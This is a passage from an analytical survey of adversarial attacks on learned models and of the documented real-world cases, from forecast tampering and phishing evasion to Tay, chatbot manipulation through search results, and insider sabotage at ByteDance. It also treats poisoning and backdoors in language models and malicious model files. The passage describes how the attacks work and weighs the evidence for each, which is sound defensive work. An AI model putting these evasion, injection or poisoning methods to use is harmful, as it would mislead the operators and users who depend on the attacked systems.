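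Someone with this access could more simply make the victim brake by cutting in front of it or pushing the cardboard into the road. The subtle methods are easier to deny, since the attacker stays in lane or isn't there at all. The driving method leaves some evidence, because its paths change acceleration unusually often. A rule based on these changes caught 88% of Zhang and colleagues' attack paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones, far too many for a car to treat every flagged driver as hostile. Training on attacked paths seems more practical. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that this training improved performance under attack by 46% and worsened performance on ordinary traffic by 3%.

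### Models that predict the results of their own actions

A world model predicts what will happen if the system that contains it takes a particular action. A planner can use it to compare many possible actions and choose the best. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), identifies attacks at every stage of such a system, from the observations it collects to the feedback it learns from. Its example for the planning stage is Cao and colleagues' attack on the controls.

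An attacker can change a system's choice only by changing which action it predicts to be best. Suppose a robot picks the action with the lowest predicted cost, and its model predicts 2 for stopping, 3 for turning and 10 for driving on. Adding 5 to all three predictions doesn't change its choice. Lowering the prediction for turning by slightly more than 1 makes the robot turn, but if the original predictions were right, turning is only 1 worse than stopping. To make the robot drive on, the attacker must lower that prediction by more than 8. A small corruption can therefore do only limited harm in a single decision, unless the model was already badly wrong.

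Even without an attacker, planners tend to find the places where a model is badly wrong. The survey notes that a planner can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. When a planner compares thousands of actions, one such error is enough to cause a poor choice.

Some developers use a world model only in training, where it generates imagined experience for another model to learn from. The finished system may never use the world model again but can keep biases learned from it, so an attacker who corrupts the world model during training may not need access later. According to the survey, researchers still need to measure how often a wrong prediction leads to unsafe behaviour in operation. Until they do, nobody can say with much confidence how little access is enough to sabotage a model.

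### Altering the weather forecast

Grid operators need a forecast of demand to decide a day ahead which power stations to run. The forecasting model typically uses past demand, the date and time, and predicted temperatures. Operators can keep the model and their own records private, but they often get the temperatures from an outside service. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) asked what an attacker could do by changing only those temperatures.

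They trained three kinds of neural network on hourly Swiss demand from 2015 to 2017. The attacker didn't know the models' parameters, but could choose the temperature changes either by training a surrogate model on past data or by querying the target with each temperature slightly higher and slightly lower to see which way the forecast moved. The table shows the average error when the attacker could change each temperature by up to 4°F (about 2.2°C).

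| Forecasting model | No attack | With a surrogate | With queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM, a recurrent network with longer memory | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

Even when limited to changes of 1°F, the attacker could move the forecast by more than 500 megawatts (MW) in some hours. Demand was normally between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) reports the same figure for an attacker who uses queries.

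Real demand can't be that sensitive to temperature. If it changed by 500 MW per degree Fahrenheit, a 10°F difference between two days would change it by 5,000 MW, more than the whole normal range. The attack must therefore exploit mistakes in what the networks learned, and a simpler forecasting model might not share them. An operator could easily run one alongside the network to spot suspicious forecasts.

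Chen and colleagues then simulated a grid with seven generators, whose operator scheduled enough of them to meet the forecast plus a 3% reserve. A forecast that is 10% too low leaves a shortfall several times larger than this reserve. When the attacker lowered the forecasts, the operator had to cut off some customers on 19 of 70 days with the surrogate method and 22 with the query method. Raising the forecasts mostly wasted money. On the worst days, it added four to five times the normal hourly cost of $72,000, or about 17% to 21% of a normal day's cost.

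The simulated operator couldn't start another generator or buy electricity from abroad once the day had begun. A real operator who can do either would have fewer blackouts. But the simulation also left out the limits of the power lines, and Chen and colleagues expect that including them would make the damage worse.

### Who could change the temperatures, and who would notice?

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter the weather data, but don't show how. An employee of the weather service could do it, as could someone who breaks into the service or tampers with its connection to the operator. Changing the forecast for all customers would be risky because many people could notice, so the attacker would do better to send false figures only to the operator.

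The surrogate method requires little else. Chen and colleagues downloaded the demand data from a public European database, and an attacker could do the same. However, they trained their surrogate on exactly the same data as the target, and they warn that the attack might be weaker if the data differed. The query method is less plausible for an outsider, unless the operator buys its forecasts from a company that also sells them to others.

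Comparing the altered temperatures with those from a second weather service could expose the attack. If the two services normally agree to within 2°F, a change of 4°F should stand out on the first day. The claim that the attack is hard to detect rests on the altered temperatures looking much like the original ones, which is a much weaker test.

The operator can also detect the attack by comparing the forecast with actual demand. The recurrent network's normal error of 1.58% is about 130 MW when demand is 8,000 MW, so if demand runs 1,000 MW above the forecast, the operator will know within hours that something is wrong, though not necessarily what. An attacker might therefore cause one bad day this way, but probably not 70 without anyone investigating.

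Chen and colleagues believed they were the first to evaluate the security of load forecasting, and they describe no real attack. Later work has mostly refined how attacks are calculated. For example, *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) computes the best possible attack within a fixed limit for one class of neural network, and proposes training on attacked data as a defence.

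Anyone inside the operator's network could change the demand forecast or the generator schedule directly, without the mathematics this attack requires. The attack is useful mainly to someone who can alter only the weather data. That person has few alternatives, because absurd or missing temperatures would alert the operator immediately.

### False manuals and false sensor readings

Predictive maintenance means repairing a machine when a model forecasts that it will soon fail. In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) tested a system in which one model reads an engine's sensors and forecasts how many cycles of use the engine has left. A language model then takes this forecast, looks up the maintenance procedure in a collection of manuals and issues a work order.

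The threat model includes one attacker who can add documents to the collection and another who can change each sensor reading by a limited amount. It assumes that neither can tamper with the forecasting model, the data used to set the defence's thresholds, the rule for turning a forecast into a decision, or the defence's code. These are strong assumptions about how well a company protects its computers.

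The defence has two parts. The first checks the forecast against physics. An engine's remaining life can't rise, and it can't fall by more than one cycle for each cycle the engine runs, so a forecast of 30 cycles is suspicious if recent ones were about 100, and the case goes to a person. The second compares the language model's decision with the one the rule gives for the same forecast, and rejects the model's decision if the two differ. The table shows how often each attack led to the wrong decision.

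| Defence | False document | False sensor readings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 29% | 54% | 67% |
| Forecast check | 26% | 8% | 9% |
| Decision check | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Both checks | 0% | 12% | 12% |

As Arunkumar and colleagues point out, the 0% is guaranteed because the check rejects any level of urgency that the rule wouldn't have chosen. By itself, the decision check makes the sensor attack worse. The language model sometimes ordered a cautious inspection despite a false forecast, and the check made it follow the forecast. Even without an attacker, the language model departed from the rule on 41% of ordinary queries when it had only written instructions, mostly by ordering an inspection where the rule called for something else.

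As printed, the rule triggers immediate maintenance only if the forecast plus a margin of about 28 cycles is below 25, which would require a negative forecast. The margin was presumably subtracted in the experiments, because otherwise the sensor attack could hardly have caused the reported false alarms.

An attacker who knows the forecast check and has one attempt could cause a false alarm on 4.6% of readings from healthy engines, compared with 52.9% under a simpler check that only requires the forecast to stay within a fixed range. Lowering the forecast a little at a time, so that each false value makes the next look normal, raised the 4.6% rate to 63.8%, but this takes at least four readings. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the system can set off the check and send 96.1% of cases to a person.

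Hiding a failure was harder than faking one. The attacker could typically lower a forecast by 67 cycles but raise it by only about 9. Hidden failures may still matter more, because Arunkumar and colleagues put the cost of a missed failure at $50,000 and that of an unnecessary repair at $200. Without the checks, the sensor attack produced false alarms on 70.2% of readings from healthy engines, for an average loss of about $140 per reading. A stealthy attacker could hide the danger in 22.1% of readings from failing engines, for an average loss of about $11,000 per reading if each led to a missed failure.

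These figures come from simulated engines. On data from a real compressor on the Porto metro, even with the forecast check, a stealthy attacker could hide the danger in 18.3% of readings taken near failure.

An attacker needs only permission to add a document to the manuals, which a supplier of service bulletins might have. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote their false documents from templates and had no real examples to study. The same bulletin could mislead a human mechanic, but a mechanic might question it. The automated system gives the document's author a way to reach the engine that they wouldn't otherwise have. The author can also cause the wrong part or technician to be ordered, and the two checks do little to stop this. A third check, on where each detail of a work order came from, stopped it but sent 24% of the affected cases to a person.

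The sensor attacker needs continuing access to the readings. The attack in the table also requires a disturbance fitted to a forecasting model. A person who tampers with sensors on the engine can probably damage the engine too. Someone who can only edit the readings in a database can't damage it that way, so a false forecast may be their most direct way to do harm.

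## Who has attacked learned models in practice, and with what access?

Researchers carried out almost all the attacks described so far. Attacks by other people are harder to study, because attackers rarely explain their methods and victims often have reasons to say little. In August 2022, the public AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it that month and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

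In 2020, the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. The search doesn't support this prediction, but it doesn't disprove it either, because the database isn't a list of cyberattacks and a report about a fooled spam filter may contain neither search phrase. The recorded cases fall into rough groups by the attacker's access.

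### Spammers and phishers

Many attackers have only an ordinary user's access. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, describe a spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture on Facebook with text that persuades people to click a link. The spammer needs an account, and most malicious activity on Facebook comes from fake or stolen accounts.

Facebook runs three layers of checks, for automation, fake accounts and unusual activity, before a model classifies the content of a post. The layers share information. If an account looks suspicious but not clearly fake, Facebook may limit how fast the account can act instead of blocking it. When a layer flags a post as malicious, Facebook can ban the user, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait. If the first three layers work well, most violations that reach the content models are small in scale and come from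 real users.

Spammers can still succeed by trying many times. Suppose each of the four layers independently stops 80% of spam. Only 0.16% gets through all four, but a spammer who makes a million attempts gets 1,600 posts through. This spammer needs many accounts but no knowledge of the models. The case study is a first-hand description of Facebook's defences, but it doesn't include counts of attacks or successes, so we can't tell from it how often spammers fool the content models.

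A second case study, by Apruzzese and colleagues, comes closer to measuring this. They searched the records of a security company whose detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The detector applies several image classifiers to a screenshot of each page, for example to recognise logos and find login forms. It blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends uncertain cases to human analysts.

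The researchers limited their search to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most in July 2022. They started from 9,174 pages that the detector had been uncertain about that month and looked for any that somebody might have altered to fool it. They stopped after 4,600 pages, when they had found 100. The other 4,500 pages they reviewed were unlike anything in the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo. The table shows what the phishers had done to the 100 pages.

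| Change to the page | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropped image | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some phishers combined tricks. Many of the changes stop software from reading the company's name in a picture, and phishers have used such tricks for decades. These tricks require no access to the model, only control of the web page, which every phisher has.

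The pages partly succeeded, since they left the detector uncertain and an analyst had to review them. The records don't show how many people entered their passwords. The study also can't include the most successful attacks, because the detector would have allowed any page it confidently classified as harmless, and no analyst would have seen it.

The researchers also accept that they can't prove how a phisher made a particular page. The phisher could have chosen a blur by guessing or by computing gradients. Even if analysts could recognise gradient-based pages on sight, finding none among 100 would be compatible with a true share of up to about 3%. Guessing is still the more likely explanation, because all the tricks in the table are easy to think of. The study covers one company and one month, but it is unusually good evidence because the researchers looked for attacks instead of waiting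 for reports.

### Tay and the traffic cones

Some outsiders have attacked a system openly. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with the public. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* recounts that users fed it coordinated abuse and that Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. The attackers needed only the ability to send messages. If they wanted to embarrass Microsoft or get the service shut down, they succeeded.

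CyberDefenders classifies the case as data poisoning. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, does too, and describes the case as evidence that users can quickly redirect a model's behaviour. The outcome is well documented, but the mechanism is less clear. A chatbot can produce an insult because a user asked it to repeat one, because the insult appeared earlier in the conversation, or because training on abusive messages changed its parameters. Only the last would be poisoning. Measuring such a change would require putting the same questions to copies of the model saved before and after the abuse, and neither account reports such a test.

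If Tay did learn from the abuse, its attackers had an unusual advantage. When a model learns from whoever talks to it, a crowd of hostile users can supply much of the new data. They also see the results at once, so they can repeat whatever works.

According to news reports from July 2023, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless Waymo and Cruise cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stayed where they were until someone removed the cones. The activists needed physical access to a car in the street but no knowledge of its software.

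The cones stopped the cars, but possibly without causing any model to make an error. Stopping is a reasonable response to an unexpected object on the bonnet. An observer can't tell whether a model misclassified the cone, recognised it correctly, or played no part because a hand-written rule stopped the car when something blocked a sensor. More accurate models might therefore not have prevented the stops.

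### False text that chatbots repeat

Other people try to influence language models by publishing false text. A developer may include this text in the training data, which changes the model's parameters slightly. Or a chatbot may find the text with a search tool when someone asks a question, and add it to the model's input. This doesn't change the parameters, so the text stops having any effect once the search tool no longer finds it.

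*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an article about which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs. The article gave the journalist first place in an invented championship. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, the AI answers at the top of Google's search results, and ChatGPT all repeated the claims. The article did not fool Anthropic's Claude. Some answers noted that the article might be a joke, so the journalist added that it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat the article more seriously.

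The journalist almost certainly did not change the chatbots' training data, despite the title of Schneier's post. Training and releasing a new version of a large language model normally takes much longer than a day, while a search tool can find a new page within hours. The answers also changed after the journalist edited the article, which suggests that the chatbots were reading the current page. By the definitions used for image classifiers, the stunt was closer to evasion than to poisoning, because the journalist changed the model's input and left the model itself unchanged.

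The subject was also unusually easy, because presumably nobody else had published a ranking of journalists by hot dogs eaten, so the search tools had no competing pages to find. A made-up trigger word works against a spam filter for a similar reason. A false claim about a well-known subject would have to compete with many accurate pages, and the stunt doesn't show whether it would succeed. Hershkovitz points out that people were manipulating search rankings with link farms and content spam long before chatbots existed.

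The Pravda network, which Hershkovitz describes as linked to Russia, is a larger and more serious campaign. It has placed manipulated material in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz writes that this material "may later be scraped" into training data or reach users through a search tool. He is right to be cautious, because the material's publication doesn't establish that any model learned from it.

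A chatbot repeating one of the network's claims isn't enough to show an effect on training, because the chatbot may have found the claim online. A better test would turn off the search tool and ask the same questions of two versions of a model, one trained before the campaign and one after. Even then, the newer version might have learned the claim from ordinary news coverage of the campaign. The cleanest test would train two models that differ only in whether their data include the network's pages, but only a developer with a lot of computing power could do this.

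Poison Fountain, a campaign that appeared in January 2026, aims to damage the training of AI models. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, which summarises coverage by The Register, the organisers ask website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted data, including computer code with subtle logical errors. They see AI as a threat and think regulation may not be enough to contain it. They were encouraged by research in which a small amount of malicious data significantly impaired a model.

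That research gives them only limited support, because a few hundred documents were enough only to plant a backdoor. To make a model write worse code in general, the campaign would have to outweigh all the correct code in the training data. Because the organisers have announced the campaign, developers can also look for its links and exclude the pages they lead to. The campaign is good evidence that some people have the motive and access to attempt poisoning, but SC Media reports no measured effect on any model.

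The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China*, an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, describes a covert trade in inserting false data and backdoors into large models. The monitor classifies this as an incident, meaning that harm has occurred or is occurring, and mentions misinformation and disrupted markets. But the summary, which the OECD marks as AI-generated, names no model, attacker or measured effect. The entry may describe something real, but it doesn't give enough detail to tell whether anyone changed a trained model or just published pages for chatbots to find.

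### The intern at ByteDance

Insiders may already have the access that outsiders lack. In October 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). The intern, Tian Keyu, had been a master's student at Peking University.

Accounts of what Tian did differ widely. ByteDance gave its version in an internal memo in November 2024, which SHINE's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* describes. Tian gave his on a podcast in October 2026. Former colleagues then circulated a document, signed by three of them, that disputes his account. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares his account with theirs.

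| | ByteDance's memo | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | About ten days | Four months |
| What he did | Altered code | Stopped or froze another intern's program about five times | Altered code used in several stages of training |
| What it affected | One research project | The other intern's experiments | An image project and a larger video project |
| Reason | Unhappy with how resources were shared | Unhappy with how the other intern treated colleagues | – |

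Tian says a ChatGPT-style tool helped him write the program that stopped the other intern's work. He denies that he was competing for computing power, but IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, relaying a Bloomberg interview, reports that he hoped to free it for other researchers. The two statements are compatible if he did not want it for himself.

Whether someone stopped a program or altered its code matters more than the motive. Stopping a training run delays a model without changing what it learns, but altering the code that selects the training examples or processes the gradients can make the model worse even if the training data are clean. The former colleagues say they found files of this kind in Tian's personal directory.

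According to the former colleagues, the sabotage first affected LlamaGen, an image project that used no more than 100 graphics processors, and then Goku, a video project that ByteDance began in April 2024. From May to July, Goku's training often went wrong. The team checked logs, restarted runs and tried to reproduce the faults on other machines, but couldn't easily tell whether the cause was the hardware, data, settings or code. The former colleagues say Tian took part in the meetings where the team tried to find out.

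Faults that come and go are particularly hard to trace. Suppose a fault ruins 20% of training runs. After the team changes something, the next run has an 80% chance of going well even if the change did nothing. The team would need 14 good runs in a row before the chance of seeing them by luck fell below 5%. If each run occupies many machines for days, testing every possible cause this way is impractical.

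The former colleagues say they discovered the tampering by accident. On 30 July, someone noticed strange changes to the code that loads training data on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it, and the team found the files in Tian's directory the next day. If this is right, a team of specialists worked for months on faults that a colleague was causing.

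The courts haven't settled which account is correct. ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court, as The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) reported. The company also demanded a public apology. According to 凤凰网, the court awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance has appealed, and the case was still open in mid-October 2026. Neither ByteDance nor Tian had responded to the new allegations when the article appeared.

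The amount of damage is equally uncertain. ByteDance said in its memo that only one research project was affected and that online claims of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were grossly exaggerated. It may have wanted to play down its losses in public, but it was also suing for damages, which gave it a reason not to understate them too much. The best-supported conclusion is that an insider deliberately disrupted training, which Tian admits. None of the accounts describes a finished model that gave false answers to customers.

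### Deleting a company's models

A Beijing court sentenced another insider, an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang, to five years and ten months in prison. Wang also had to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes the case as the city's first criminal prosecution for damaging an AI model.

星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong report on the case, gives the details. In the summer of 2024, Wang's department moved its data to new servers and told its staff that they would lose the right to use the old ones. But his old password still worked, and on 3 September he logged in. He found no files from his own department, entered a command that deleted the files of the company's AI games department, and went home.

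Maintenance staff noticed the problem and stopped the command 17 hours later. By then it had deleted 89 terabytes, including training material and models the company had developed itself. If the deletion ran at a steady rate, it removed about 5 terabytes an hour, so an alarm that led staff to stop it within the first hour would have saved almost all of the data.

Wang said he thought the files were no longer needed. Prosecutors found that he had agreed to let an acquaintance secretly use the company's computers, and concluded that he was making room for the acquaintance's model. An appeal court upheld his criminal conviction and sentence, so the case is much better established than the one at ByteDance.

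But Wang didn't make any model give a wrong answer, and according to prosecutors he wasn't even trying to harm the models. He destroyed files, which someone with administrator access can do to any kind of software. To prevent this, a company would need to keep backups and promptly revoke old access rights, and the research on poisoning and evasion wouldn't help.

Of the insiders, the resentful labelling staff in Grosse and colleagues' earlier survey may have most clearly intended to corrupt what a model learned. They could change only labels, so they had far less access than Tian or Wang. The only evidence for this case is one anonymous answer to a questionnaire, which includes no measurement of the damage.

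### Malicious files in model repositories

Suppliers of models can also have strong access, because they choose all the parameters. Public repositories such as Hugging Face let people upload trained models for others to download. Hershkovitz argues that, in matters of national security, governments should treat these repositories as part of what an attacker can reach.

Most of the attacks that security companies have reported in these repositories are ordinary malware. Some model files use a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the model. The computer follows these instructions when it opens the file, so an attacker can add harmful ones, such as a command to connect to the attacker's machine. Security companies have been finding files like this since at least 2024. The victim is whoever opens the file, and the model inside may make good predictions or not work at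 all.

An attacker can also tamper with a model's predictions by changing its parameters so that it gives a wrong answer to certain inputs, then uploading it as a normal model. The file contains no suspicious commands, and the changed parameters look like any others. Developers can block attacks that hide commands in model files by accepting only formats that store numbers and no instructions, but this doesn't prevent tampering with the parameters.

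The number of malicious model files therefore doesn't show how many models have been sabotaged. A scanner that looks for dangerous commands would find malware but miss a backdoor, however many files it scanned. But an attacker whose malware runs on a developer's computer may be able to reach the training data, code and parameters, and would then have the same access as an insider.

### What the MITRE ATLAS list counts

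The best-known catalogue of such attacks is ATLAS, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It began in 2020 as a project with Microsoft and others, and lists methods used to attack AI systems, with case studies. CyberDefenders counts 57 case studies in the May 2026 release, while EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* gives 68. The two totals probably come from different releases, since MITRE (2026) describes work to expand the catalogue and speed up its reporting.

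Neither total is a number of crimes. CyberDefenders calls the case studies real attacks on real systems, but its main example is a 2020 exercise by Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them. The team targeted an internal model that decided whether to grant requests for cloud computing resources. They queried the model until they could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy got wrong, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

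The exercise is useful evidence that a transfer attack can work on a company's live system, not only in a laboratory. The team succeeded at the system level without changing the code. But the exercise doesn't show that anyone outside Microsoft has tried the same attack, or would have had enough access to the internal model to do so.

CyberDefenders describes three other examples from the catalogue: Tay, evasion of malware detectors, and manipulation of language models through hidden instructions and other prompts. It says researchers and red teams have repeatedly demonstrated the evasion of malware detectors. The language-model example is a general class of attack rather than a single event. Only Tay is clearly an attack by outsiders who weren't testing the system for its owner or for research.

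Other descriptions of ATLAS are more careful. EC-Council says that the case studies come from both actual incidents and security research, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS™* (2025) mentions both observed attacks and red-team demonstrations. Because the totals combine real attacks with research, a reader has to check who carried out each attack to count the criminal cases.

Hershkovitz also mixes research demonstrations with real attacks, presenting four prominent real-world cases of data poisoning: Tay, the manipulation of Wikipedia and LAION in 2023, the Pravda network, and the poisoning of a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. But the Wikipedia and LAION case is the research by Carlini and colleagues, who made no edits to Wikipedia and put no poisoned pictures on the web. Hershkovitz describes the warfarin case as a research study in the list of contents.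 Of the other two cases, the mechanism is uncertain for Tay, and the effect on training is only a possibility for Pravda.

Hershkovitz's conclusion that data poisoning "is no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" is right in the sense that researchers have shown how to do it and hostile groups are publishing false material. But there aren't several confirmed cases of outsiders corrupting an important model through its training data, and none of these four cases is a confirmed example.

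### How much a missing record proves

A short list of incidents could mean that attacks are rare, or that most go unreported. For an attack to enter the record, the victim must notice that something is wrong, recognise it as deliberate, and tell somebody outside the organisation. The expected number of recorded attacks is therefore

number of attacks × chance of notice × chance of recognition × chance of publication.

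Suppose victims notice 10% of attacks, recognise half of those as deliberate, and publish 10% of the ones they recognise. Then one attack in 200 is recorded. If there were 200 attacks, the chance that none was recorded would be about 37%, so an empty record would be weak evidence against 200 attacks. If victims instead published 80% of all attacks, the chance of missing all of three attacks would be less than 1%, so an empty record would be strong evidence against even three.

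In the ByteDance case, the team noticed the faults quickly but took months to recognise sabotage, according to the former colleagues. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 and confirmed it publicly only in October, after rumours had spread. The case might never have become public if nobody had looked at the code on that one machine, or if nobody had posted about it.

Victims are more likely to notice some kinds of attack than others. A robotaxi with a cone on its bonnet is impossible to miss, and so were Tay's abusive tweets. If attacks like these had been common in 2016 or 2023, people would probably have heard about many more of them.

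Evasion is harder to notice because a successful attack looks like normal operation. A detector that accepts a phishing page raises no alarm, and the company may learn of the mistake only when a customer complains. Even then, an altered page looks much like one that the detector would have missed anyway. Backdoors are the hardest to notice because, as Hershkovitz points out, an attacker could plant one long before a crisis and leave it inactive until then. The lack of recorded backdoors is therefore very weak evidence that none exist.

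Few organisations seem to be looking for attacks, either, judging by Mink and colleagues' interviews. The record therefore probably over-represents crude attacks, which are easier to notice and recognise. This weakens the argument that real attackers use only simple tricks, but it isn't evidence that they use sophisticated ones.

Organisations could learn more by checking a random sample of their models' decisions, including the confident ones, against what later turned out to be true. In the phishing study, that would have meant reviewing some of the pages the detector allowed. If reviewers who could recognise a successful attack found none in 1,000 of these pages chosen at random, such attacks would probably make up less than 0.3% of the allowed pages. Finding out how an attacker made a page is harder. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that digital forensics might eventually help distinguish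 inputs made with gradients from those made by educated guessing.

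## When is attacking the model the cheapest way to the goal?

Few attackers in the public record did anything technically difficult. This may be because difficult attacks are poor value. Suppose that a route to the attacker's goal succeeds with probability q, brings a gain G if it succeeds, costs C to attempt and carries an expected penalty L, which is the chance of getting caught times the cost of getting caught. The route is then worth

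q × G − C − L.

An attacker who compares routes this way will attack the model only if that is worth more than every other route, including doing nothing, which is worth zero.

### The attacker's choice

Take a gain of 10,000 and no penalty. The attacker can compute an optimised attack on the model or try a crude trick.

| Route | Chance of success | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised attack | 0.8 | 9,000 | −1,000 |
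| Crude trick | 0.3 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Optimised attack at a lower cost | 0.8 | 1,000 | 7,000 |

The optimised attack usually works, but at a cost of 9,000 it loses money. It does better than the crude trick if it costs less than 5,500.

The optimised attack can also be the better choice without getting cheaper. If the gain is 20,000, the optimised attack is worth 7,000 and the crude trick 5,500. Reusing the work can also favour the optimised attack. If a method that costs 9,000 works equally well on two victims, it earns 7,000 in total, while two crude tricks earn 5,000.

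Retrying without penalty helps the crude attacker most. Someone who can repeat the crude trick until it works needs 3.3 attempts on average and earns about 8,300. The optimised attack, also repeated until it works, earns 8,750 at 1,000 per attempt, so its lead almost disappears. If each failed attempt costs the attacker another 1,000, for example in lost accounts, the crude trick earns 6,000 and the optimised attack 8,500. Penalising failures therefore makes attacks less profitable but also gives the remaining attackers a reason to improve their methods.

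Most attackers seem to use routes that don't involve a model. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* summarises the 2026 annual report of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a flaw in a remote-access service. This figure covers cyber incidents in general, so it doesn't show how often attackers who wanted to sabotage a model chose these routes.

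### The company's choice

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, asked when a company should pay for a robust model, meaning one that an attacker can't easily fool. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs c, and a mistake caused by an attacker costs a. The expected costs per prediction are

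ordinary model: c(1 − p)(1 − A) + ap

robust model: c(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + ap(1 − A + z).

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the robust model is worthwhile only if z is less than p × A. In the paper's example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Solving the equation for unequal costs gives

z = apA / (c(1 − p) + ap).

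In the same example, the company could give up 8.7 percentage points of accuracy if an attacker's success cost ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, and 47.7 points if it cost a hundred times as much. Raff and colleagues accept that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude. A bank that mistakenly approves an honest borrower may recover the money, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad.

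The difference matters at realistic values of z. In a comparison by Fenaux and colleagues, defended image classifiers had an error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images 6.3 percentage points higher than undefended ones. If a company's model had the same increase in errors and all mistakes did equal harm, attacks would have to make up 6.7% of its inputs before the defended model was worthwhile. If a successful attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, 0.7% would be enough.

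The formula favours robust models because it assumes that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds and that a robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on any others. The better of the two defences that survived Athalye and colleagues' tests classified only 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. Using that figure raises the thresholds to about 12% and 1.3%. These estimates are rough because they combine results from separate studies, but they show how much the thresholds depend on the cost of a successful attack.

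Robust models also cost more to train. If all mistakes cost the same, robust training is worthwhile only when the extra training cost per prediction is less than c × (pA − z). Suppose robust training costs an extra $1 million, spread over 10 million predictions, and lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. In the 95% example, it is then worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than about $22. If z is greater than pA, robust training is not worthwhile at any value of c.

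Raff and colleagues say that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. That seems high for the standard method, since training against a ten-step attack takes about 11 gradient computations for each one in ordinary training. However, a robust model may also need to be larger.

They conclude that most companies shouldn't build robust models now. They base this on their own judgement of how likely each attack is, not on measurements. They call white-box attacks impractical because anyone with that much access probably has an easier option. For example, someone who can secretly alter a medical scan to fool a diagnostic model could more easily alter the patient's record. They consider evasion realistic for attackers with little or partial knowledge, but cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33%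 of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers.

I find their verdict on poisoning less convincing. They put its probability at about zero, partly because an attacker who must alter a lot of data could put the effort to better use elsewhere. But Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to create a backdoor, and an attacker could once have controlled thousands of pictures in a public dataset for $60 a year. An attack that costs $60 and gains $10,000 breaks even with a 0.6% chance of success. The attacker seems to lack a reliable way to profit from the poisoned model, since they often can't choose who trains on the data or what the model is used for.

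### Would the claimed attacks have paid?

Raff and colleagues examined eight attacks, mostly from the ATLAS catalogue, that others had presented as real or practical. They asked whether the attacker had passed up an easier route, whether success would have given a real attacker what they wanted, and whether the defender could have stopped the attack with existing tools outside machine learning. They also noted whether the attack used only research data, whether it was a non-malicious test of a realistic system, and whether someone had reported the weakness to a company that then fixed it.

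| Case | Main objections | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Malware disguised with text that Cylance's detector trusted | Reported to the company, perhaps never used by criminals | Robust model |
| Copy of a machine-translation service | Research setting; one language pair isn't a rival product | None needed |
| Leaked data and code from a face-recognition company | Reported to the company | Offline storage, less detailed answers, robust model |
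| Printed patch on a hat to avoid face recognition | Research setting; easier routes; the patch attracts attention | Cropping the picture, human check |
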